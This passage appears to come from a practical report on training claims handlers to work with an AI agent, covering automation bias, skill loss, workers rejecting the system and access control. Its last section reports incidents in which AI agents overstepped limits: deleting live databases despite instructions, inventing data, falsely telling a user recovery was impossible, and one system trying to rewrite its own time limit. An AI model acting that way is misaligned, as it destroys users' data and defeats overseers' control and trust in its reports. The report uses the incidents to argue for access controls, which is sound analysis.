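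Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had skipped some of the readings they needed. The other five had opened every reading, but four of them seemed not to have taken in what the readings showed. A log of which documents a handler opened is therefore weak evidence that she checked them. In practice sessions, the trainer can ask her to write down the address on the invoice, which she can't do without reading it.

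*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review that Manzey co-wrote, is more pessimistic, concluding that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is consistent with the experiments if it means that training can't eliminate the bias. Fewer students followed wrong advice after meeting an early failure, but two still did. The experiments used students and a machine with a handful of known faults, which they could learn in an afternoon. Nobody has run the same comparison with claims handlers and a language-model agent that can be wrong in many more ways.

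### Why feedback matters

Students in these simulations found out fairly quickly when the aid had failed. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when people don't find out. In the first of its four experiments, 123 students answered 30 difficult questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. The assistant was right in all of the first four conversations for some students and wrong in all four for others. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how much the students still relied on it. Students saw the correct answer after each conversation in this experiment, but not in the next one.

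| How often the assistant persuaded people | Assistant had been right | Assistant had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With the correct answer shown each time | 67% | 21% |
| Without it | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, people relied on an assistant that had always been wrong at least as much as on one that had always been right. They tended to rely heavily at first and cut back only when they saw evidence of errors, so a user who never sees such evidence may never cut back.

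The questions were so hard that people in a trial run got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing between the two options. Participants therefore had little chance of judging the advice well, whereas an experienced handler has more knowledge to draw on. Jones and colleagues found that assistants were more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood only if the person had initially been very confident in their own answer. But a handler who approves a wrong payment may not find out for weeks, if ever, while with practice claims she can learn the right answer within a minute.

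Too many errors in practice could make handlers trust the agent too little. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) reports an experiment in which 577 people saw an AI tool fail at drawing diagrams between 10% and 50% of the time. The more errors they saw, the less they would later pay to use it. That is sensible if the tool really fails that often. But if one practice claim in four is wrong when the agent's true rate is one in 25, handlers may expect too many errors when they return to work. The trainer should tell them the true rate and count their false alarms as well as their misses.

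### Rules for working with AI

Some training prescribes a way of working, which can do harm even when the method sounds sensible. Farach and colleagues, who work for Microsoft, ran an experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. during a training day. Each of the 194 pairs of employees had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI. Half of the pairs could use Microsoft's Copilot assistant however they liked. The others had to discuss the plan on a video call and have Copilot write a draft from the transcript.

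Of the 97 pairs who could work as they liked, 93 produced a document, compared with 71 of the 97 pairs who had to follow the protocol. The protocol pairs' documents also scored lower, averaging 10.7 points out of 22, compared with 15.6 for the other pairs.

Several weaknesses make the size of this gap uncertain. The free pairs worked in the morning and the others in the afternoon, although tiredness could explain the whole gap only if its effect were about three times the largest found in time-of-day research. A language model graded the documents and favoured long ones, which accounts for about a third of the gap. Many pairs also had trouble connecting to their video call. But the 22 pairs who followed the protocol as intended still averaged 12.5, against 17.2 for the free pairs with comparable records.

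Later that day, the employees worked alone on a second document. Half had standard training in Copilot's features, and half had coaching to treat it as a "thought partner". Average scores did not differ reliably. Counting everyone assigned to each group, 67 of 194 people with the coaching got full marks (35%), compared with 76 of 194 without it (39%). Among only those who handed in a document, 77% of people with the coaching got full marks, compared with 62% of the rest. However, Farach and colleagues warn that more people in the coached group handed in nothing, and they chose to compare full marks only after seeing that most scores were at the maximum.

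Neither task measured whether people caught the AI's mistakes. The experiment gives the claims office a reason to try any new procedure with a few handlers before requiring it for all 20.

Encouraging people to criticise the agent's work more isn't enough either. For KPMG's *Shaping Early-Career Success in the Age of AI* (2026), the accounting firm and the University of Texas at Austin had 523 of its early-career staff work with an agent on tasks that resembled client work. The researchers compared the results with what the agent produced alone:

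| Result | Share of staff | How they worked |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the agent alone | 50.1% | Framed the problem, applied knowledge of the field and refined the work over several rounds |
| About the same | 25.8% | Accepted the agent's work with little scrutiny |
| Worse than the agent alone | 24.1% | Criticised its work, but often over irrelevant points |

The people who made the work worse had scored as well on foundational skills as those who improved it. KPMG also concludes that fluency with AI tools did not distinguish the best performers. The worst group resembles a handler in the 40-claim test who raises many objections but can't tell the wrong claims from the correct ones.

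KPMG believes that people can learn to close this gap, and has built a training programme around the habits of the best group. The study did not test whether such training works. It sorted people by their results and then described how they had worked, so the habits may reflect ability that training would not give to others. Luck probably also put some people in the wrong group. KPMG advises clients on training and redesigning jobs, so it has a commercial interest in the claim that training can close the gap.

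### How far experience protects

An office might hope that its veterans need less training. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, though, wrong suggestions misled even the most experienced radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* also gives the results for the group in between:

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
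|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the moderately experienced radiologists did barely better than the beginners. Radiologists are probably misled less often in a clinic, where the suggestions are wrong far less often and patients depend on the answers. The experiment shows that experts can be misled by wrong suggestions, but it doesn't measure how often this happens at work.

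Experts can also be misled when the AI fails to flag a problem. The review describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The study was small and had an unusually large number of errors, but its result matches what the spacecraft students did when no alarm sounded. A senior handler might likewise take an empty "Not found" column as a sign that nothing is missing.

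People may rely too much on advice from other people as well as from machines. In another experiment that the review cites, physicians saw the same wrong advice attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and it harmed their accuracy about equally. Handlers who defer too readily to the agent may also defer too readily to a senior colleague, so the manager should not assume that a second reviewer will avoid this problem.

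### Losing skill and never gaining it

The best-known evidence that people lose skill by working with AI comes from colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and the usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to point out possible growths, counting only examinations done without the AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the detection rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before the system arrived (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% in the three months after (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

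The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so other changes between the periods could explain some or all of the fall. The season changed, and the patients examined without AI in the second period may have been different, for instance if doctors tended to use the AI for those at higher risk. Adjusting statistically for some of these differences did not remove the association, but this can't account for differences that nobody recorded. Three months are also too short to show whether the doctors would have recovered or got worse. The doctors may even have lost no skill and only paid less attention when the AI was off.

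In a separate randomised trial of 685 patients, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% while it was in use. A hospital that always has the system on might find more adenomas, even if its doctors have become worse at finding them without it. Their unaided skill would still matter when the system failed, and presumably when they had to notice something it had missed.

Beginners may never acquire the skill. In an experiment that Anthropic published in early 2026, 52 mostly junior programmers learned to use an unfamiliar Python library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and those without it averaged 67%. The assistant did not significantly speed up their work. People who asked it to explain concepts tended to do better on the quiz than those who let it write the code. The quiz came soon after a single short session,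 so it does not measure what they would have known after a month on the job.

A new claims handler who approves the agent's valuations from her first day is in a similar position. Asking the agent why one repair estimate is higher than the other would probably teach her more than asking it for the sum.

### How pilots stay in practice

Airlines have faced this problem for decades, because autopilots fly most of a typical flight. In the United States, an airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and three landings in the previous 90 days, in that type of aircraft or an approved simulator. Pilots also return to the simulator regularly to rehearse engine failures and other emergencies that they may never meet in the air. In 2013 the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, urged airlines to give pilots chances to fly by hand on ordinary flights when the workload is low.

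A count of landings doesn't measure every skill a pilot needs. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that their aircraft control and instrument scanning had held up fairly well, even though they seldom practised. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. Claims work consists almost entirely of this kind of thinking, so copying policy numbers on a day without AI would not maintain a handler's judgement about damp.

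### A programme for the claims office

The claims office could combine these methods, though the evidence for them is uneven:

| Part of the programme | What handlers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Spend an hour on what the agent can see and do, and on its known errors | General AI training was not enough for physicians; nobody has measured how much it helped |
| Practice on real errors | Check closed claims that contain mistakes the agent has made | Small experiments with students and a simulated machine |
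| Immediate feedback | See the right answer after each practice claim | Experiments by Jones and colleagues, with general questions instead of work tasks |
| Test | Take the 40-claim test, with new claims | Measures the catch rate, but may not improve it |
| Unaided work | Settle claims without the agent one day in ten | One before-and-after study suggests that skill declines; none shows that this schedule prevents it |
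| Retraining after updates | Practise on any new kinds of error | No direct test; it follows from the finding that practice helps only with the kind of error practised |

For the practice sessions, the manager could choose 30 closed claims and put errors in six of them. Some errors should be wrong sums and others omissions, such as a missing document that the agent failed to mention. As soon as the handler decides, the software shows her the right answer and the document that proves it. If she missed an error, she has to find the relevant line herself before going on. If she flagged a correct payment, she sees why it was correct. Spreading the claims over several weeks makes sense because there was a hint in the spacecraft experiment that one early lesson may fade.

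At 20 minutes per claim and $1 a minute, the practice costs $600 per handler. Each percentage point added to a handler's hit rate on awkward claims saves $3.20 per claim, or $2,560 a year over about 800 awkward claims. The practice therefore pays for itself if it raises her hit rate by a quarter of a point for a year without adding false alarms. But if it raises both her hit rate and her false-alarm rate by five points, and her objections overturn payments, the office loses another $4,000 a year. Making handlers more discerning, rather than just more suspicious, therefore matters much more than the cost of the course.

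The manager can answer that question by training ten handlers, chosen at random, before the other ten, and giving all 20 the 40-claim test between the two rounds of training. This provides the untrained comparison group that the physicians' trial lacked, at no extra cost. As in the comparison of two screens, a small gain in the hit rate might not show up.

The days without the agent should include difficult claims, because simple ones require little thought. To find out whether skills are declining, the manager needs to measure them before the agent arrives. *Augmentation or erosion?* proposes regular audits of unaided work for hospitals, but notes that nobody yet knows how often to hold them or how small a decline they could detect. The detectable decline is easier to estimate for an office. If a specialist audits 200 unaided claims each quarter, a fall in correct decisions from 90% to 80%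 would probably be visible, but a fall to 85% could easily go unnoticed. At $20 a claim, each audit costs $4,000. Each handler contributes only ten claims, so the audit measures the office as a whole.

New handlers should settle claims without the agent until their work passes the same audit. No study shows how long that takes. The manager will be under pressure to end this period early, because a beginner using the agent looks productive from the first week.

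When the supplier announces a new model, the manager can run it on a few hundred closed claims before it goes live and have a specialist sort its errors by kind. If it has started to confuse building cover with contents cover, each handler gets five or six practice claims on that confusion. If it no longer misreads addresses, most of the practice claims on that error can be removed. Some suppliers change the model without notice, so the office can also run the same set of closed claims through the agent every Monday, in the copy of the claims system that makes no payments. One changed answer may be chance, but several new errors of the same kind are a reason to call the supplier and schedule a practice session.

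## Responding when workers reject the system

Even after training, some handlers may keep valuing claims by hand or recalculate every payment the agent proposes. Parasuraman and Riley would call this disuse, but the handlers may be right to do so. They work with the agent every day, so they may have noticed that it is bad at some kinds of claim before anyone measured its errors.

### Whether the rejection is a mistake

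To find out, the manager needs the agent's error rate on the kinds of claim that handlers reject, the handlers' own error rate on them, and the time each way of working takes. Suppose handlers refuse to use the agent for leaks and thefts, which make up equal halves of the awkward claims. Valuing one by hand takes 45 minutes. With the agent, a handler spends 20 minutes checking, catches half the errors and needs another 25 minutes to correct each one she catches. Her time costs $1 a minute, and an error that gets through costs $2,000. A specialist audits 100 claims of each kind done each way:

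| | Leaks | Thefts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's error rate before checking | 24% | 8% |
| Handlers' error rate by hand | 8% | 8% |
| Cost per claim with the agent (time + losses) | $23 + $240 = $263 | $21 + $80 = $101 |
| Cost per claim by hand (time + losses) | $45 + $160 = $205 | $45 + $160 = $205 |

Each time the handlers reject the agent's work, they save the office $58 on a leak but cost it $104 on a theft. If the manager had averaged leaks and thefts together, the agent would have looked slightly better overall ($182 per claim against $205), and she would have pressed the handlers to use it for leaks as well. If handlers also overturn 2% of the agent's correct payments, that adds less than $10 per claim, so rejecting the agent's work would still save money on leaks and lose money on thefts.

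People who reject a piece of work have often spent time checking it first. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that software projects rejected 46% of the fixes that coding agents proposed. When the fix itself was inadequate, the reviewer had a median of 103 changed lines to read. A handler who checks the agent's valuation of a leak for 20 minutes, rejects it and starts again spends 65 minutes in total. So once the audit has shown that leaks are better valued by hand, the office should stop the agent from valuing them.

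### When programmers reject an agent's comments

The largest study of why people reject an agent's work comes from code review, in which someone reads a proposed change to a program before the project accepts it. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, examined 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, an agent that reviews code, along with the programmers' replies. Programmers accepted 36.4% of the comments, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%. They gave these reasons for the 17,500 rejections:

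| Reason | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| The problem did not exist | 43.3% |
| The programmer had chosen a weaker solution on purpose | 23.7% |
| The programmer preferred to write it another way | 18.3% |
| The comment was outside the purpose of the change | 10.0% |
| Someone had already dealt with it | 4.7% |

Comments that were wrong, redundant or out of scope account for 58% of the rejections, or about a third of all the comments in the study. In one such comment, CodeRabbit warned of an endless loop that could not occur because the server controlled when to stop. Some of the other rejections also seem sensible, such as when one programmer declined to add error handling because the code was only a prototype.

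The 56.3% figure is less reliable than it looks. Lin and colleagues included only comments that got a reply, about 9% of the 332,693 they had collected, and a programmer who agrees with a comment may fix the code without replying. GPT-5.1 sorted most of the replies and was instructed to count a reply as a rejection unless the programmer accepted the suggestion or called in another person, so a question to CodeRabbit would also count as a rejection. The programmers gave the reasons themselves, and some of the problems they dismissed may have been real. The data end in September 2025, and the share of accepted comments had been rising by about half a percentage point a month.

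Other ways of counting give very different results. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) found that only 29% of 54,713 comments by three other agents remained unresolved. However, a programmer can mark a comment as resolved without changing any code. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) counted only valid comments and found that programmers changed their code after 60% of those written by people, but after 0.9% to 19.2% of those written by AI, depending on the tool. Unless the valid AI comments were mostly trivial, programmers were ignoring good advice as well as bad.

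A rejection rate is therefore as hard to interpret as an approval rate. The claims manager can learn more by having a specialist judge 50 rejected valuations than by counting all the rejections. She should also be wary of the small model that Lin and colleagues propose, which predicts which comments people will reject and withholds them. Such a model learns people's habits, including their mistakes, so in the claims office it would hide the agent's good work on theft claims along with its bad work on leak claims.

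### Losing confidence after seeing an error

People sometimes reject a system that outperforms them. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had 361 people forecast how well business students had done from details in their applications. Some first saw a statistical model's forecasts for 15 students next to the actual results. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus for ten more students. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than they were.

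The pattern held in a second forecasting task, in which people's forecasts had nearly twice as much error as the model's. Across the five studies, 741 people saw the model's forecasts alongside their own or another person's. Of these, 83% saw the model do better, yet as a group they were among the least likely to choose it. In the first study, people who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's forecasts. Seeing their own errors barely changed people's confidence in themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people forgive a person's mistake more readily than a machine's.

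In these studies, people had to use the model for every forecast or not at all. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same three researchers, relaxed that condition. In one experiment, 288 people predicted school students' test results. They were told that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people could not change the model's predictions, 32% chose to use it. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose to use it, and they adjusted its predictions by only 4.7 percentiles on average. People who could make changes also forecast more accurately, because more of them relied on the model. In a later experiment, the size of the permitted change did not affect how many people chose the model.

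For the claims office, this suggests letting handlers adjust the agent's sum within a limit, say 10%, without asking anyone. On a payment of $1,400, that is $140 either way. Handlers also need a way to stop a payment altogether, because a $140 reduction would be no help when they find that the damp is years old. Being able to make small adjustments also makes people more willing to use a system, even if it works badly. That would help with theft claims, but on leak claims it would only make handlers more comfortable with a worse method.

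### When people prefer the machine's advice

Other experiments found the opposite preference, for advice from algorithms over advice from people. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, showed them all the same estimate of 163 pounds, and let them guess again. Half were told that the estimate came from an algorithm, and half that it came from other people. Each person's score was the fraction of the distance they moved towards the estimate, so someone who went from 143 pounds to 153 scored 0.5. The average score was 0.45 for people who thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 for those who thought it came from other people.

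These findings are compatible with aversion, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake and were comparing it with other people's judgement. Their preference for the algorithm weakened when they chose between it and their own estimate. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living also gave the algorithm less weight than the public did, and their accuracy suffered. Experienced claims handlers compare the agent with themselves and see its errors, so they are more likely to trust it too little, while new handlers may trust it too much.

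Pooled results show that people's acceptance of AI depends heavily on the task. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results on consumers and found a small average aversion to AI (*d* = −0.21, about a fifth of a standard deviation), which varied widely with the setting. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* describes another analysis, of more than 160 studies, which found that people preferred AI only when they thought it was more capable than a person and saw no need for personal treatment. Claims handlers might therefore accept an AI agent's estimate for a broken window but object to its letter to a bereaved claimant.

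### Tests with newer systems

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested how much control people would give to an agent that bargained better than they did. Groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. In one game the agent suggested offers, in another it commented on the player's own offers, and in a third it could act for the player. Of the 243 participants, 44% preferred the agent that suggested offers and 19% preferred the one that could act for them. However, groups gained significantly more only when they could let the agent act. Its suggestions were good in the other games too, but people altered or ignored them.

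Rejecting the agent led to worse results here, but the researchers had picked a game at which it was known to beat people. The benefit to individual players was also less certain than the benefit to the group. If the agent had been bad at valuing leaks, the players who overrode it would have done better.

People may also respond too little to differences in reliability. In the diagram experiment from *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, people bid for the chance to use the tool to earn 50 cents. At the failure rates they had seen (10%, 30% or 50%), that chance was worth 45, 35 or 25 cents. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, so people undervalued the most reliable tool by the most. Some may have bid low because they had to write the tool's instructions themselves and doubted their skill. Errors on easy diagrams did not discourage people significantly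 more than errors on hard ones.

### Fear for one's job

Better accuracy figures won't reassure a handler who expects the agent to replace her. Dietvorst and colleagues noticed that people were more willing to bet on a model against a stranger's forecasts than against their own, and suggested that people may be more averse to a model that threatens to replace them. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from comparing separate experiments in which nobody's job was at risk.

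At Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, the threat to nurses' jobs was real. The nurses returned to work in February 2026 after a 41-day strike. HealthLeaders' *NYC Nurses Strike Sees Wins, Some Nurses Say Contracts Fall Short* reports that the new contracts were the first in which every hospital accepted limits on AI. According to Prism's *New York City nurses say AI is replacing them* (2026), nurses who reviewed whether insurers would cover patients' care then had to start using Datavant, a tool that speeds up the exchange of records with insurers. On May 28, the hospital told 12 of these nurses that their jobs would end on July 12.

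The nurses' union at Montefiore says AI is replacing nurses, but a hospital spokesperson told the Bronx Times that the software is a "nonclinical program" that helps with paperwork. The Rupture Brief's *Montefiore Nurses File a Second Grievance Over Jobs Sent to Datavant* (2026) describes two formal complaints. In the first, the union argued that the hospital had skipped a meeting the contract requires when AI reduces staffing. It filed the second, reported in December, because it suspects managers are doing work reserved for its members. Hospital executives say they do not know exactly which technology Datavant uses, so the two sides still disagree about whether the contract's AI clause applies.

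Handlers who have read about this case could reasonably want the agent to fail its trial. Before the trial, the claims manager should tell them in writing what will happen to their jobs if the agent succeeds. If the company hasn't decided, she should say so, because a promise the company later breaks would discredit everything else she tells them about the agent.

### Loss of control and blame

People may accept an agent's help but object to losing the final decision. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 tasks at home and at work. Many were willing to let AI do much of a task as long as a person kept oversight or the final say. Those who feared losing personal fulfilment wanted less automation. Respondents only stated their preferences, and they might behave differently with a real agent.

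Workers also have a rational reason to reject a system when they are blamed only for the errors they let through. Suppose the manager reprimands a handler for each wrong payment she approves, but nobody notices when she overturns a correct one. The office is best served if she objects only when the warning signs are strong, but she can best protect herself by objecting to everything. Retraining her would not help until the manager changed what she is blamed for.

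Workers can also get into trouble for correctly rejecting a system. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* tells the story of Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada. A computer alert suggested that a patient had sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and the nurse in charge told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter, realised that the patient's kidneys might not cope with the fluid, and refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered a drug instead. This is Hart's account. The hospital would not discuss the case but said that AI supports its staff's judgement and does not supersede it.

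### The monitor that a hospital withdrew

A dispute at UC Davis Health in California shows what can happen when managers choose a system without involving the people who will use it. The dispute was over the BioButton, a small sensor worn on the chest that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing, with software that alerts nurses to changes. It is much simpler than an agent, but the nurses had to deal with its output in much the same way. In November 2023, the hospital and the maker, BioIntelliSense, announced the BioButton's use with bone marrow transplant and cancer patients and called the programme "transformational".

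Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative, had asked for a formal discussion before the sensor's launch, as the union's contract allowed. She told Scientific American that nurses wanted to know how the sensor would work on different bodies and how quickly they had to respond to alerts, but managers had few clear answers. Managers said the sensor could help detect strokes caused by bleeding. Beebe objected that the vital signs it measured change late in such a stroke, after slurred speech or trouble waking. Once the sensor was in use, she found the alerts vague and often followed up on them only to find no problem. She also felt that managers treated questions as resistance to technology.

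The hospital stopped using the BioButton after about a year. Beebe says nurses noticed the sickest patients' decline much faster than the device did. The hospital says it tested the device alongside its existing monitors and decided against it because the alerts offered no clear advantage. Neither gave figures, but by both accounts the device did not clearly improve on what the hospital already had, so the nurses' doubts do not look like aversion to a better system.

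The same device had a warmer reception at Houston Methodist in Texas, where a nurse manager told KFF Health News in 2024 that "the staff loves it". A manager's word is weak evidence of what staff think. Still, the device let nurses there check vital signs less often by hand, while at UC Davis it may have added work because its alerts came on top of the existing monitors.

### What supports involving workers

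The best reason to involve workers early is that they know things the buyers don't. The hospital could have tested Beebe's point about strokes against past patients' records before anyone wore a sensor. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Scientific American that his team had doctors but no nurses until the chief nursing officer objected. He now advises asking nurses first, because they know what is really happening.

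There is less evidence that participation improves results. At Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, a wound care nurse proposed a tool that predicts which patients will develop bedsores. An executive there says many staff use it, partly because the nurse trains her colleagues herself. But staff may also use it simply because it is a good tool, and high use does not prove that patients get fewer sores. The experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues support giving people some control over a system's output, which is different from giving them a say in choosing the system.

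Figures from suppliers and managers call for even more caution. A supplier's survey of its customers usually misses people who have stopped using the product, and a satisfied user may still be approving wrong work. Mount Sinai also has an agent, Sofiya, that phones patients before heart procedures. The director of the unit says it saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months, but a nurse testified to the city council that nurses still have to check its work. The time those checks take has to be subtracted to find the actual saving.

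### Introducing the agent in the claims office

The manager can start with a four-week trial of five volunteers. The software can assign each volunteer's awkward claims at random, half with the agent and half without. Comparing the volunteers with the other 15 handlers would be misleading, because volunteers probably like the agent more. If each volunteer handles four awkward claims a day, the trial will give 200 claims each way, and a specialist can audit all 400 for $8,000. A trial of this size would probably reveal a doubling of the error rate from 8% to 16%, but could easily miss a rise to 12%. The manager should also write down beforehand which result would end the trial, so that nobody can change it afterwards.

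Volunteers need a way to report faults and get answers. Each report should have a named person responsible for it and get a reply within a week, saying that the office has fixed the fault, won't fix it and why, or doesn't consider it a fault. If three handlers report that the agent misjudges old damp, the specialist can look at leaks first, long before the audit is complete.

Handlers should also have the right to override the agent without penalty. The Montefiore contract has a clause of this kind, which bars the hospital from requiring AI that overrides reasonable clinical decisions. According to McGraw Hill's *Nurses Say AI Isn't Ready to Replace Human Workers* (2025), nursing unions want the right to disregard AI alerts even where hospital protocol requires a response. The objection is that some overrides will stop correct payments. A second check by a colleague limits this problem, and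 the handler can help by giving her reason in a sentence. The manager can then use wrong overrides as practice claims, without counting them against anyone.

When the audit ends, everyone in the office should see the results, including the agent's failures, the handlers' own error rates and the minutes spent on checks and corrections. If the results resemble the figures for leaks and thefts, the agent stops valuing leaks, and the handlers who distrusted it on leaks get the credit. The results may not persuade them about thefts, since many of the people in Dietvorst's experiments had seen the model outperform them and still relied on their own judgment. The manager can let those handlers adjust the agent's theft valuations for a few months, then repeat the audit.

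## Controlling access and assigning responsibility

A handler who wrongly rejects the agent's work wastes time but leaves the claim unchanged. A user who gives an agent too much access, or passes on its work unread, can do irreversible damage. Such cases usually combine misuse by the user with what Parasuraman and Riley called abuse by designers and managers. An organisation that only disciplines the user is likely to have the same accident again.

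### Three kinds of harm

In July 2025, software investor Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, whose customers create programs by describing what they want. He was nine days into building an app, according to an interview quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing should change, and had told the agent to show him every proposed change before making it. The agent deleted his live database anyway. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent also made up reports and user data, according to SFist (2025), and told Lemkin that recovery was impossible.

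Lemkin seems to have believed this, although The Stack found that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback that also covered databases. Replit did recover the data. Lemkin made a mistake by relying on the agent's account of the damage it had done when he could have asked the company. Replit made a more serious one by leaving the agent able to change the live database during a freeze that existed only as words in a conversation. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said afterwards that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

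An AI can invent court citations without access to any other system. Someone asks a chatbot for legal arguments, receives references to cases that do not exist, and files them. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a list kept by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* puts the total at 129 cases around May 2025, and *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) puts it at 1,545 on 4 June 2026. Vaquill (2026) reports 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. The list has therefore grown by about five cases a day since June. It can't show what share of filings contain invented citations, and part of the growth may come from judges and opponents looking harder. The party at fault may not be a lawyer.

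User error explains more here than in the Replit case, because anyone can look up a citation before filing it. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000, ordered a three-hour course and wrote that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse". Suppliers share some of the blame. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found that specialist research tools gave invented content at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they retrieve real legal documents before answering. Newer tools may do better, but a lawyer who had paid for one of these had some reason to expect real cases. The same page mentions a new court rule that requires filings to include a statement verifying that the authorities they cite exist. The rule makes the duty explicit, but lawyers can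 sign the statement without checking. Software that looks up every citation would be harder to skip, and Charlotin offers a program that does this.

The workplace incident happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent had a problem with its credentials and tried to fix it alone. According to Techzine, it used a software key meant for a limited function that in practice gave broad powers at Railway, the company's cloud provider. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports that one request to Railway deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds. Euronews (2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

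Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, writes that Crane's agent had been instructed not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. Crane blamed "systemic failures" and presented the case as a warning to other companies. He has an obvious interest in that explanation, since his own company's key and backups were within the agent's reach. But he could reasonably have expected the key to allow only the actions it was created for.

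| | What the user could have done | What the supplier or employer could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Asked the company whether the data was recoverable | Locked the live database during the freeze |
| Court filings | Looked up every citation | Checked citations automatically, and refused to file without a record of the check |
| PocketOS | Kept the key away from the agent, and the backups under another account | Limited the key to its purpose, and required a person's approval for deletions |

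### Why instructions are not access controls

Lemkin and Crane had both told their agents not to do what the agents then did. Withholding a permission prevents an action that a written instruction only makes less likely. The limit also has to be kept where the agent can't edit it. Passi and Singh give the example of the AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research. When its experiments ran past the time limit, it tried to rewrite the code that set the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

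Backups need the same separation. On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and Claude deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. As Cross (2026) reports in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, he recovered them because Dropbox had kept earlier versions where Claude could not reach them. Renumbering pages is a much more harmless task than repairing a database, but Baude fared better than Crane because of where his copies were stored.

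Supervision can't replace these arrangements, because agents act too fast. Cross also describes an incident from September 2026 in which Claude Code deleted roughly 48,000 real files in 103 seconds. Its instructions allowed it to change only a test copy, but a Windows feature that links one folder to another led it to misread where the copy ended. Most of the files would have been gone before a person could notice and stop it.

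Nobody knows how often this happens. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, and a collection of cases can't show how often agents run without causing damage. The figure shows only that Lemkin's and Crane's cases were not the only ones.

### Unchecked work and unapproved tools

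Surveys give some idea of how many people skip checks, although they rely on people admitting it. About a fifth of the software practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed admitted approving requests by default. In 2025, the University of Melbourne and KPMG published a much larger survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About two-thirds of the employees who used AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said AI had led them to make mistakes at work. Nearly half said they had used AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, for example by putting company information into public tools.

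People answered the Melbourne survey before agents were common in offices, and KPMG sells advice on the problem the survey describes. Respondents also count as having relied on unevaluated output if they once accepted a chatbot's summary of a newsletter without checking it, which may have been a sensible use of time. The finding about broken rules matters more to the claims office, because a handler who pastes a claim file into her private chatbot account bypasses the approved agent's permissions, logs and payment limits.

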